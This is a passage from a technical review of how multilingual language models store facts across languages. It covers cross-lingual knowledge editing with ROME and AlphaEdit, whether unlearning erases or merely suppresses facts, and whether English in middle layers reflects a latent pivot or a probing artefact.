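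Training on all the Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English model. Leaving out the sentences about the subjects removed 14.2 of those points, so about 70 per cent of the gain depended on those sentences. The control shows that having less text did not cause the loss. There was still some transfer from English. The model that never saw the subjects in Persian was right on 39.9 per cent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 per cent of those it did not, while the English model had almost no such gap.

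Transfer was weaker for facts about the Persian-speaking world. Of the general facts the strictest model knew in English, it also got 41.5 per cent right in Persian, but only 25.0 per cent of the Persian-related ones. The second figure rests on very few cases, because the model knew only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts in English (21.1 per cent) and got six of those right in Persian. Oji and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely English text mentions the Persian-related subjects, a median of 284 times against 196,000 for the general ones. Even for subjects with between one and ten million English mentions, though, the transfer rate was only 51 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the model that had read all the Persian text.

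If a model learned a fact only in English and can state it in Persian through transfer, it has no separate Persian copy, so removing the English copy should remove the Persian answer too. If the model learned the fact in both languages, a Persian copy may remain after the English one is removed. Experiments on TOFU's fictitious authors, when the model was trained on them in only one language, could therefore make removal look more thorough than it would be for a fact learned in several languages, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada.

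The Persian results do not prove that a second copy exists, though. Removing every mention of Einstein from the Persian text also removes the model's chance to learn that his Persian name refers to the man described in the English text. The model could have a single store that the Persian question fails to reach. The neutral sentences partly address this, because they kept the names and accuracy still fell to 28.0 per cent. But these sentences were repetitive and uninformative, and Oji and colleagues suggest they may have taught the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of each subject.

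The model that lost only the sentences containing both subject and object is also hard to interpret. Oji and colleagues attribute its score of 40.0 per cent to neighbouring sentences that reveal the fact. This is probably partly right, since the model also did better than the strictest one on facts it did not know in English (30.1 against 24.4 per cent). However, its advantage was larger on facts it did know in English, at 9 points instead of about 6. Ordinary Persian text about Einstein may therefore help a model access what it learned in English, as well as teaching it the fact again.

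### Why training might produce two copies

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, looked for the causes of separation in models small enough to train many times, typically with about 2 million parameters. The models learned where and when invented people were born and died, in two artificial languages that shared only names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they were trained on them in, but scored from 40 to 100 per cent when asked in the other language.

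The models that transferred facts well between the two languages represented the same fact more similarly in both. Blum and colleagues scored this similarity using facts that the model had read in both languages. Across training runs, the score's correlation with accuracy in the other language was 0.97 when the score was calculated from internal states and 0.94 when it was calculated from gradients, which describe how each training example would change the weights. Two examples with similar gradients depend on similar weights, which is not always true of examples with similar internal states. In the models that transferred badly, then, even a fact that the model had read in both languages tended to depend on different weights in each. This is probably the most direct evidence for separate copies, although it comes from very small models and artificial languages.

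The separation began early in training, in models that learned to tell the languages apart before they learned the facts. Blum and colleagues identify two conditions that encourage it. The first is that the language helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. To test this, they added the same new facts while either evening out how often each answer appeared in the two languages or exaggerating the difference. Facts transferred worst when the difference was exaggerated. The second condition is that the language is easy to recognise. Models that read text letter by letter transferred facts better when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals.

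On this account, English and Dutch are more likely to share the fact about Ottawa than English and Urdu, which has a different script. Blum and colleagues found some support for this in four full-sized open models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers in a language agreed with their English answers more often when that language shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69.

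In their experiments, models transferred facts between languages better when a larger share of the facts appeared in both. A model trained with 30 per cent of facts in both languages reached perfect transfer, while an otherwise similar one with 8 per cent did not. This complicates the link between a fact's origin and the number of copies. A model trained on a fact in both languages can store it twice, but whether it does so depends on how far it has already separated the two languages.

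Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, constructed a worst case by training models on the same kind of English text in several codes, each with its own tokens. An ideal model would discover that the codes were equivalent and learn English once, but models with up to about a billion parameters learned more slowly as the number of codes grew and ended up with worse predictions. Models that started with identical word vectors for every code learned as efficiently as a model with one code, which shows that a single store was possible even though ordinary training did not produce one.

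When translations between the codes were added to the training text, the models learned to translate almost perfectly. With only two codes, this did not improve their predictions on ordinary text. With eight codes it did, but only when translations made up a large share of the training text. The models could therefore translate without pooling what they had learned in each code. This matters for the entity-alignment study by Liu and colleagues, which treated a correct translation of a name as a sign that the model connects the two languages. Real languages offer more clues than these codes, such as names and numbers that look the same. Howe and Wingate also trained small models on English and Chinese Wikipedia and found that sharing one vocabulary between the languages, instead of using two separate ones, helped little. They do not claim that this holds for larger models.

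### How far an edit made in English reaches

Editing is a more direct test of weights in large models. If English and Urdu rely on the same weights for a fact, an edit based on English prompts should change the Urdu answer too. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) used editing methods to measure sharing in this way and found that a model can answer consistently in two languages without a shared representation, particularly when the scripts differ. Script similarity was the dominant factor in sharing, as Blum and colleagues' account would predict. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites this work to support the claim that models often store apparently consistent knowledge twice. *CLM-Bench* (2026) compared Chinese and English edits in models such as Llama-3 and Qwen2 and found that they pointed in nearly perpendicular directions and acted independently. The paper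 takes this as evidence that the languages store facts in separate subspaces.

That conclusion may go too far, because an edit can fail to spread for reasons that have to do with the editing method. ROME's arithmetic shows how. In the lookup table that ROME edits, the "key" *k* is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject, and multiplying it by the matrix *W* gives the "value" that the layer adds to the running state. To change that value by an amount *r*, ROME looks for a change Δ*W* that satisfies Δ*W k* = *r* and disturbs other keys as little as possible. The disturbance depends on *C*, the uncentred covariance of the keys, which records how heavily keys from ordinary text use each direction. The solution is

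Δ*W* = *r* (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Applied to *k*, this gives exactly *r*. Applied to another key *k′*, such as the one for the same subject in Urdu, it gives

Δ*W k′* = *r* × (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k′*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The Urdu key therefore receives a fraction of the same change. If both keys have length 1 and *C* is the identity matrix, that fraction equals the overlap between them. For example, a hypothetical key with an overlap of 0.9 would receive 90 per cent of the change, and one with 0.2 would receive 20 per cent.

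In a real model *C* is not the identity, and ROME avoids directions that many other keys use. Take as keys the two states from the earlier two-neuron example, (3, 1, 0) for English and (3, 0, 1) for Urdu. If *C* were the identity, Urdu would receive 9/10 of the change. But suppose other keys use the first direction so heavily that *C* has the value 100 there and 1 in the other two directions. The top of the fraction is then 9/100 and the bottom is 9/100 + 1, so Urdu receives only about 8 per cent of the change, even though the two keys look almost the same.

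In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this fraction in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They made edits in English and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. In Llama, the fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. At layer 20, where they made their ROME edits, it was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. Gemma's values were generally lower.

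They also checked how the edits changed the models' answers. The table shows how far English edits shifted each model from the old answer towards the new one. An increase of 1 multiplies the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's by about 2.7. AlphaEdit is a later method related to ROME that edits several layers and restricts its changes to directions that existing keys hardly use.

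| Model and method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ROME | 0.24 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, ROME | 2.58 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 13.81 | 12.62 | 8.64 | 9.85 | 6.06 |

The two middle rows show the pattern that separate copies would produce, with a large effect in English, a smaller one in German and very little elsewhere. ROME barely worked on Llama even in English, so the first row is weak evidence for or against separate copies. The last row seems to favour a shared store, but those edits may have disrupted the model more generally, because when Verma and colleagues made them in Urdu instead, English answers moved by 12.79 and Urdu answers by only 1.91.

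The drop in the AlphaEdit results for Llama also looks less steep when compared with the effects of edits made in each language. Those same-language edits moved Hindi by 0.82, Urdu by 0.68 and Chinese by 1.19. An English edit had about a third of the effect of a Hindi edit on Hindi answers, and about a seventh of the effect of a Chinese edit on Chinese answers. In German, the English edit worked better than the German one.

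### Is the method or the storage at fault?

Verma and colleagues identify a second obstacle besides a small fraction. The change that an English edit writes may point in the wrong direction for Urdu. Call the English change *r*₁ and the change that a native Urdu edit would write *r*₂. After the English edit, Urdu still lacks *r*₂ − *αr*₁, where *α* is the fraction from the formula. The researchers split *r*₂ into a part parallel to *r*₁ and a part perpendicular to it. No value of *α* can supply the perpendicular part. In Llama's layer 20, that part was about 0.9 times as long as *r*₁ for each of the four languages.

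The choice of layer does not explain this mismatch. The researchers picked the best of seven layers for each of 82 facts in each language, using information that a real editor would not have, and the mismatch fell only to between 0.77 and 0.80. The best layer for editing a fact may also not be the one that holds it. They also trained Llama to bring its internal states for translated facts closer together. This raised the fraction from 0.015 to 0.517 for Urdu and from 0.212 to 0.858 for German, but the mismatch in direction hardly changed. After this training, English edits succeeded more often in Urdu and Chinese, about as often as before in Hindi, and less often in German.

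A comparison within English makes the mismatch harder to interpret as separate storage. For 21 facts, the mismatch between an English sentence and an English paraphrase was 0.72. It was 0.83 when the sentence was reversed, as in "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" for "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". The mismatch between English and German was also 0.83, while for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese it ranged from 0.92 to 1.03. Few people would take the 0.72 to mean that a model stores a new copy of a fact for every English phrasing, so much of the mismatch must come from how these methods calculate an edit. Only the excess in the more distant languages might reflect separate storage.

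Verma and colleagues say that the two causes interact. The methods calculate the whole change from the language of the edit, and the model's languages differ in both their keys and the changes they need. The researchers state that their results apply only to ROME and related methods and do not rule out shared representations.

Defenders of a shared store can also argue that the keys differ by language but retrieve the same content. The invented keys from the previous example show that this is possible. If the layer's support for Ottawa is the first number of the key, the English key (3, 1, 0) and the Urdu key (3, 0, 1) both give 3 through the same weight, so there is only one copy. If ROME then removes Ottawa using the English key, it barely changes that weight, because other keys use the first number so heavily, and instead puts a large negative weight on the second number. The English support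 falls to 0, but the Urdu support falls only to 2.75. The fact survives in Urdu because the edit cancelled the shared weight's effect for English without removing the weight itself, whereas setting that weight to zero would have removed the fact from both languages.

So an edit that stays in one language is not proof of a second copy. But the reply explains only the small fraction, and the alignment experiment raised that fraction considerably without making edits reliable in other languages. Defenders need a further argument to explain the mismatch in direction. They could argue that each edit targets a particular word, so a native Hindi edit has to make a Hindi word more likely, while an English edit does not. A test on facts with the same written answer in both languages, such as years, would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the fact. If the excess over an English paraphrase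 disappeared, it would have come from the wording, but if it remained, separate storage would be the better explanation.

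## The view that removal blocks the answer and leaves the fact in place

To answer "Ottawa", a model has to retrieve the capital of Canada and then put it into words in the right language. If these are separate steps, training could disrupt the second and leave the first intact. Supporters of this view argue that ordinary unlearning mostly disrupts the second step. The view is compatible with either one shared copy of the fact or several separate ones, because the block could come after retrieval in both cases.

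### Losing a correct answer in the last layers

Even without unlearning, models sometimes fail at the step of putting an answer into words. *Lost in Multilinguality* describes LLaMA2 answering a Chinese question about the capital of Canada. In the middle layers the logit lens shows "Ottawa", in English, but the model's answer is the Chinese for "Toronto". On average across the wrong answers of LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, the correct answer rose in rank through the middle layers, much as it does when the model answers correctly, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it near the end. The switch to the target language began at about layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM.

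To test whether the last layers caused the errors, the researchers bypassed them. For each language, they fitted one linear map from a late state to the final state, using only questions that the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in LLaMA2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM. A single map used for all 20 relations can hardly supply missing facts, so the extra answers must have been present in the states before the bypass. But LLaMA2 still got about 24 per cent of the questions wrong, and it may never have retrieved many of those facts. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) also start from the observation that models often fail to express in other languages what they learned mainly from English, and they try to correct this with further training.

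A very small change at this stage can lose the answer. Suppose a model's final scores are 5 for "Ottawa" and 3 for "unknown", which gives them probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent if these are the only options. A change in the last layer that takes 4 points off "Ottawa" reverses the two percentages, even though every earlier layer works as before. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that small changes to weights near the output can cause accuracy to collapse while the model's internal features stay intact.

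### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

Xiang and colleagues tested this view in several languages. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's fictitious authors, one each in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then removed two authors from each copy, using questions in one of the five languages, and tested the result in all five. They repeated the removal with five different pairs of authors, and ran a smaller version of the experiment on Gemma2-9B.

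Their main unlearning method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to a question, in this case a refusal over the true answer. Before unlearning, a model answered that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for French literature. Afterwards, it answered that it was not familiar with the topic. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by checking whether the answer and the reference answer implied each other. Human annotators agreed with these judgements 89 per cent of the time.

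The table covers questions in the language each model was fine-tuned in, where its score could fall the furthest. The last five columns show how the score changed after unlearning in each language.

| Fine-tuned and asked in | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
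| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English removed 90 of the English-tuned model's 93 points. It also removed 55 of the Turkish-tuned model's 99 points in Turkish, although that model had scored only 11 when asked in English. The same unlearning caused no measurable loss in Chinese for the Chinese-tuned model.

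Xiang and colleagues explain the Turkish result by separating retrieval from wording. An English question about an author leads to much the same internal state as the Turkish question, but the model can't turn that state into an English answer. Unlearning in English then trains the model to refuse when it reaches that state, so it also refuses in Turkish.

They tested part of this explanation by asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language it was fine-tuned in. Scores rose for all 20 language pairs. The largest gain, 61 points, came when the English-tuned model answered German questions in English. The Turkish-tuned model gained 33 points on English questions. Much of the poor performance outside the fine-tuning language therefore came from difficulty wording the answer in another language.

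Pairs with larger gains also tended to show more transfer of unlearning (r = 0.50). The correlation is only moderate, accounting for a quarter of the variation across the 20 pairs. There are clear exceptions, such as the pair with the 61-point gain, which lost only 17 points when the unlearning was in German.

The transfer results alone don't favour this view over the other two. If English and Turkish questions drew on a single store, erasing the fact from it would also lower the Turkish score, and a separate Chinese copy would explain why the Chinese score survived. Transfer could also come partly from a simpler mechanism, in which the model learns to refuse whenever it sees the author's name. This would help unlearning transfer between languages that spell the name alike. Xiang and colleagues did find that transfer was generally strongest between languages that shared both a script and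 a family, and that unlearning in English was particularly effective.

Most of the study's other results are harder to use because the scores were already low before unlearning. The Qwen models started with scores of only 4 to 16 in languages other than the one used for fine-tuning. After unlearning in English, for example, the English-tuned model's Chinese score fell from 14 to 10, which is within the margin of error.

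A Qwen model fine-tuned on all five languages avoids this problem, since it scored between 92 and 100 in each before unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered its score by 88 points in English, 49 in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. Low starting scores therefore can't explain the uneven transfer. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found uneven transfer in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23.

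Gemma's results, which come from a single run, show that the effect of unlearning depends heavily on the model. After unlearning in English, the English-tuned Gemma's score in German fell from 86 to 13, and the Chinese-tuned Gemma's score in Chinese fell from 91 to 49. Qwen's score in Chinese had not fallen after the same unlearning.

### Which layers change

If unlearning affects only wording, it should leave the early and middle layers largely unchanged. Xiang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the state at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. For questions in the language used for fine-tuning, the states stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of Qwen's layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The early change was slightly larger for Chinese. In the early and middle layers, the states for English questions and their translations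 also remained about as similar to each other as before unlearning.

The view predicts this, but Xiang and colleagues caution that cosine similarity does not measure retrieval. Two states can point in nearly the same direction without leading the model to the same fact. Even unrelated questions had high similarity in these models, so a small difference could matter.

A second analysis gave less clear results. When the researchers plotted the states along the two directions in which they varied most, the Chinese states from before and after unlearning had separated by layer 10. Unlearning also did not return the states to where they had been before fine-tuning, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the knowledge remains in a suppressed or reorganised form. However, the comparison model had never been trained on any of the authors. A retain-only model, fine-tuned on the other 198 authors,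 would be a fairer comparison, because learning about those authors also changes the states.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested which model components account for the effect of unlearning. Working in English, they trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn ten well-known concepts that each had learned in its original training. They then restored components of the original model, five layers at a time, and scored how far the output returned to the original, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the running state scored below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the neurons' activity in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored content nearly unchanged and alters how the model retrieves it.

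The score of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks because late activity in the original model depends on what that model has already retrieved, so restoring it may reintroduce the answer from the original model. The near-zero result is more convincing, but a neuron's output vector may be only part of a stored fact. In the lookup-table account behind ROME, a fact links a pattern to some content. Training could break that link without changing the content vector, which could reasonably be called erasure.

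*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) places the block much earlier, proposing that an unlearned model loses focus on the key words of the question. Asked what pay rise some health workers in Scotland had accepted, a model answered 6.5 per cent before unlearning and 7 per cent afterwards. In such a case the fact could still be in the weights, but the model would fail before retrieving it. The block's location may also depend on the unlearning method. Xiang and colleagues let training change every weight, and removal restricted to one layer may work differently.

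### Bringing the answers back

The strongest argument for suppression is that if a model gives the right answer again without anyone supplying it, the model must have kept the information in some form. Xiang and colleagues estimated a general direction in which unlearning shifts the model's states, using data about authors outside the forget set. Counteracting that shift, without changing the weights, restored about half of the lost answers in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. The direction could not have contained a removed author's birthplace or book titles, because it came from other authors' data.

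A direction estimated from English questions also restored some answers in the other four languages, and one estimated from Chinese questions worked about as well. This suggests that all five languages share part of the block. Random directions of the same size produced much smaller and less consistent gains, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the recovery.

Recovery also worked in Gemma after gradient ascent, and after a related method that makes the true answer less likely without teaching a refusal. The evidence for suppression therefore doesn't depend only on DPO with refusals, which could be expected to produce suppression because, as Yoon and colleagues argue, it trains a policy of refusing.

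The figures of 50 and 90 per cent are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the intervention on the same forget-set questions that they used to measure recovery. They did not tune the random directions separately. Someone without the answers would probably recover less. The tuning does less to weaken the evidence that the facts survived, because choosing a few settings can't supply the details of 40 answers. In Qwen, though, about half of the lost answers did not return. The model may have lost those facts, or one general direction may not be enough to recover them.

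The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model that never learned about the removed authors. Studies of image classifiers show why one is needed. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) restored much of the removed information after most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, and concluded that those methods only suppress it. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) also reports high recovery of a removed class, about 93 per cent, but the same test gave 41.5 per cent for a model retrained without that class and 25.5 per cent for an untrained one. The 93 per cent should therefore be compared with the retrained model's 41.5 per cent. Invented biographies should be harder to recover by chance than image classes, but correct guesses are still possible.

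Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make 100 successive removals from Yi-6B, an open model. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent, and brief retraining on that set brought it back to 80.0. This recovery alone doesn't show that the model had kept the removed material, because the retraining supplied it again. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, and returned to 65.0 even though the retraining used only the forget set. Much of what the model regained was probably a general ability to predict that kind of text.

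*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets a stricter standard by leaving the tested facts out of the retraining data. If retraining brings those facts back in the unlearned model but does not produce them in a model trained without them from the start, the unlearned model must have kept some information about them.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, retrained unlearned models on the removed facts and gave the same retraining to a retain-only model, which had never learned them. After one pass, the unlearned models reproduced the answers far better than the retain-only model. This is good evidence that the unlearned models still had some of the information, although it doesn't show how much.

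### Measuring how much remains

Lee and colleagues also developed a score for how much of a fact unlearning removes from a model's internal states. It requires a full model that has learned the facts, a retain-only model and an unlearned model. They give all three the same question, then copy a state from the retain-only model into the full model and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. This shows how much the full model's state at that layer contributes beyond what a model without the fact would have. Next, they copy in the unlearned model's state instead. For each layer *l*, the erased share is

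*E*(*l*) = drop with the unlearned state / drop with the retain-only state

They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers that carry the fact, giving more weight to layers where the retain-only state causes a larger drop. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's states help no more than those of a model that never learned the fact.

One test question had the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retain-only state lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned state by 0.299, so only 23 per cent of the information at that layer was gone. The overall score for this question was 0.209, but the logit lens gave 0.801, which would suggest that the model had lost most of the fact. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the states so that the lens could no longer decode the answer from them, while the full model's later layers still could.

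The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 20 TOFU authors in English. A threshold score of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not. DPO with refusals, the type of method that Xiang and colleagues mainly used, scored 0.686 in the configuration that did best on the researchers' standard tests. That score is below the threshold but well above zero, so the method isn't pure suppression. Fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" scored only 0.251, while two methods scored above 0.8.

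The effect can also vary between facts in a single model. In one model trained simply to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while names, book titles and biographical details scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no particular connection with a name, and that the training therefore changes only the output for names.

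Their results also support Xiang's caution about similarity. A related measure, which compares the overall geometry of two models' states, was poor at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from those that had not. It scored 0.648, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.971 for the patching score. However, patching tests only a model's states, not its weights. If unlearning stops a model from retrieving a fact, the states will lack the fact even if the weights still hold it. A high patching score could therefore reflect either erasure or an early block, such as the loss of focus on key words.

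Xu and colleagues came closer to lasting removal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one run, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent and recovered only to 31.5 per cent after retraining on unrelated text. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent. The researchers call the removal only "seemingly irreversible". In their main experiments, which used other methods, retraining on as little as 10 per cent of the forget set restored performance.

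### Invented authors and real facts

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that facts learned in fine-tuning may respond differently to unlearning than facts learned in pretraining, the initial training on general text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared the two in models that process both images and text. The models learned invented identities for real faces and landmarks through fine-tuning. During unlearning, performance on these invented facts collapsed much faster than performance on facts from pretraining. The paper suggests that fine-tuned facts have fewer connections to the rest of what a model has learned, and that unlearning may just reverse the recent fine-tuning.

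Ordinary unlearning may therefore erase less of a real fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, than of an invented biography, which would strengthen the case that unlearning only suppresses the answer. Hong and colleagues' results for concepts learned in pretraining also suggest suppression, but they cover only English. Xiang and colleagues' multilingual results are about invented authors, so they don't show whether a model still stores the capital of Canada after unlearning.

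## Whether the English in the middle layers is part of the computation

The logit lens often shows English words in a model's middle layers even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. How this affects removal depends on why it happens. The model may translate the question into English, work out the answer there and translate it back, which is the possibility Wendler and colleagues started from. It would then use English to retrieve the fact for an Urdu question about Canada's capital, so removing the fact for English questions would remove it for Urdu ones too. Alternatively, the middle layers may use a representation that belongs to no language but lies closest to English words. Removal would then have to change that shared representation, which training on English examples may or may not do. The English could also come from the lens itself, in which case it doesn't show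 how far a removal reaches.

### How the lens can find English that is not there

The lens can only describe a state using the output vocabulary, which serves some languages much better than others. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) counts about 21,000 Chinese tokens out of 256,000 in the vocabulary of Gemma 1 and 2, and about 25,000 out of 151,000 in Qwen's. Llama 3's developers reused over 100,000 merges (rules that each join two pieces of text into one token) from GPT-3.5 and added 27,744 more. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that nearly half of the text used to learn the added merges was non-English, which suggests that the original list served other languages poorly. If a word has no token of its own, the lens can show only a piece of it, and many other words may begin with the same piece.

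The lens can also rank an English word first when the state contains no English. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, one each for the meaning "flower", English and Chinese. The lens scores a word by multiplying each number by the word's corresponding output number and adding the results. Suppose the output numbers are (1, 1, 0) for the English word "flower" and (0.6, 0, 1) for the Chinese word. The state (5, 0, 0) holds only the meaning, but it scores 5 for the English word and 3 for the Chinese one. If these are the only two options, English gets 88 per cent of the probability. If a later layer adds 4 to the Chinese number, the scores become 5 and 7, and the percentages swap. The lens would show a Chinese word replacing an English one, although the model never translated anything. The example assumes that the English word's output numbers match the meaning more closely than the Chinese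 word's do, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on English.

### Three probes on the same states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the latent language depends on the probe. They applied three probes to the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to predict the final state, then applies the output matrix. The third was a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which does not use the vocabulary. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states at each layer and checks which distribution a new state matches best.

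Each probe gives every candidate language a probability. Dominance is the highest of these probabilities, and a pivot occurs when the top language differs from the language of the task. If a probe gives English 0.45, French 0.40 and Turkish 0.15 partway through a French question, dominance is 0.45 and the state counts as a pivot to English. Moving 0.03 from English to French would cancel the pivot. The researchers therefore counted only pivots with a dominance of at least 0.6 when they followed models through training.

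They first tested translation between languages other than English, using the lens to track known translations of each answer. Llama-2 often gave the English word a fairly high probability. This happened less in Aya-23, which is more multilingual, and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. They then used open-ended exam questions in ten languages other than English. On these, the ordinary lens gave English much more probability than in the translation tasks, while in the later layers the tuned lens and the GMM favoured the language of the question. The ordinary lens and the GMM differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

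The models also differed when probed with the GMM alone. Llama-2 pivoted both to English and to other languages. Aya-23 had a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English, and Apertus pivoted almost entirely to languages other than English. OLMo-2, a mainly English model, kept the languages separate in nearly every layer. The GMM and the lens seldom agreed on the top language in OLMo-2 or Apertus at any stage of training. The subject of the questions made little difference, nor did instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

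Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes capture different aspects of multilingual processing, so any claim about a latent language depends partly on the probe. They can't say which probe is right, because nobody can observe a latent language directly and they ran no causal tests. Their results weaken the case for an English pivot where it relies on the lens alone, but they don't show that the English is an artefact. The tuned lens is poorly suited to settling this, because it is trained to predict the final state and may show the output language too early.

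The GMM also has problems. In many models, the internal states crowd into a narrow cone and differ mainly along a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined a related GMM measure of sharing in 21 models. Before fitting its distributions, the measure keeps only the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variation. In every model that scored high on sharing, it kept only two of the 1,024 to 5,120 directions at the highest-scoring layer. A classifier using those two directions did no better than chance at telling ten languages apart, but was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time using the discarded ones. The measure also failed to detect sharing in the multilingual XGLM-4.5B, which got the same near-zero score as OPT-6.7B, a mainly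 English model, although XGLM was much better at applying skills learned in English to other languages.

Bayazit and colleagues' GMM makes the same 98 per cent cut, so some of the mixing it finds between languages could come from discarding the smaller directions. The two studies share no models, so the size of this effect is unknown. The discarded directions also matter for removal, because states that look the same across languages in their largest directions can still encode the language precisely in small ones. A small difference like this can determine which neurons respond, as the earlier example of two neurons showed.

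### An early switch to English

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that even a reliable probe shows only that a state contains some information, which the model may not use. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to find out what the language signal does. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they tried the state from a different sentence, the average state over all successful prompts, and a shift by the average difference between the states of successful and failing prompts. If these worked as well as the matching state, what the patch supplied was not specific to the sentence.

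In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches from prompts that asked for English had almost no effect before layer 15. The output switched to English between layers 15 and 16. The researchers scored the output's overlap with the correct English translation from 0 to 100. Patching with the matching sentence raised the score above that of the unpatched output by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, and patching with the wrong sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. The other two versions worked about as well. The sentence itself began to matter at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same output language, the patch with the matching sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points, and the patch with the wrong one made it 2.4 points worse.

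A multiple-choice reading test gave the same layer for content. It used questions that the model had failed in one language and answered correctly in another. With the state from the correctly answered version, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, but with a state from a different question, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25 per cent.

Switching to a language other than English was harder. Most of these switches began only around layers 22 to 24, and many failed. At best, 44 per cent of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. The order of events was the same in two other models, although in Llama the switch to English built up over several layers and was less clearly separate from content.

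| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The logit lens showed a similar pattern in Gemma. When the model translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic characters had 5 to 10 per cent of the probability up to layer 23, then 38 per cent at layer 24 and 97 per cent at layer 33. Chinese characters also began to rise at layer 24 in translations into Chinese. In translations into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, Latin script rose from about 50 per cent at layer 15 to 81 per cent at layer 17. English function words reached 47 per cent at layer 22 and then fell to 3 per cent. Qian and Scherrer interpret this as the model defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, then overriding that default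 in later layers.

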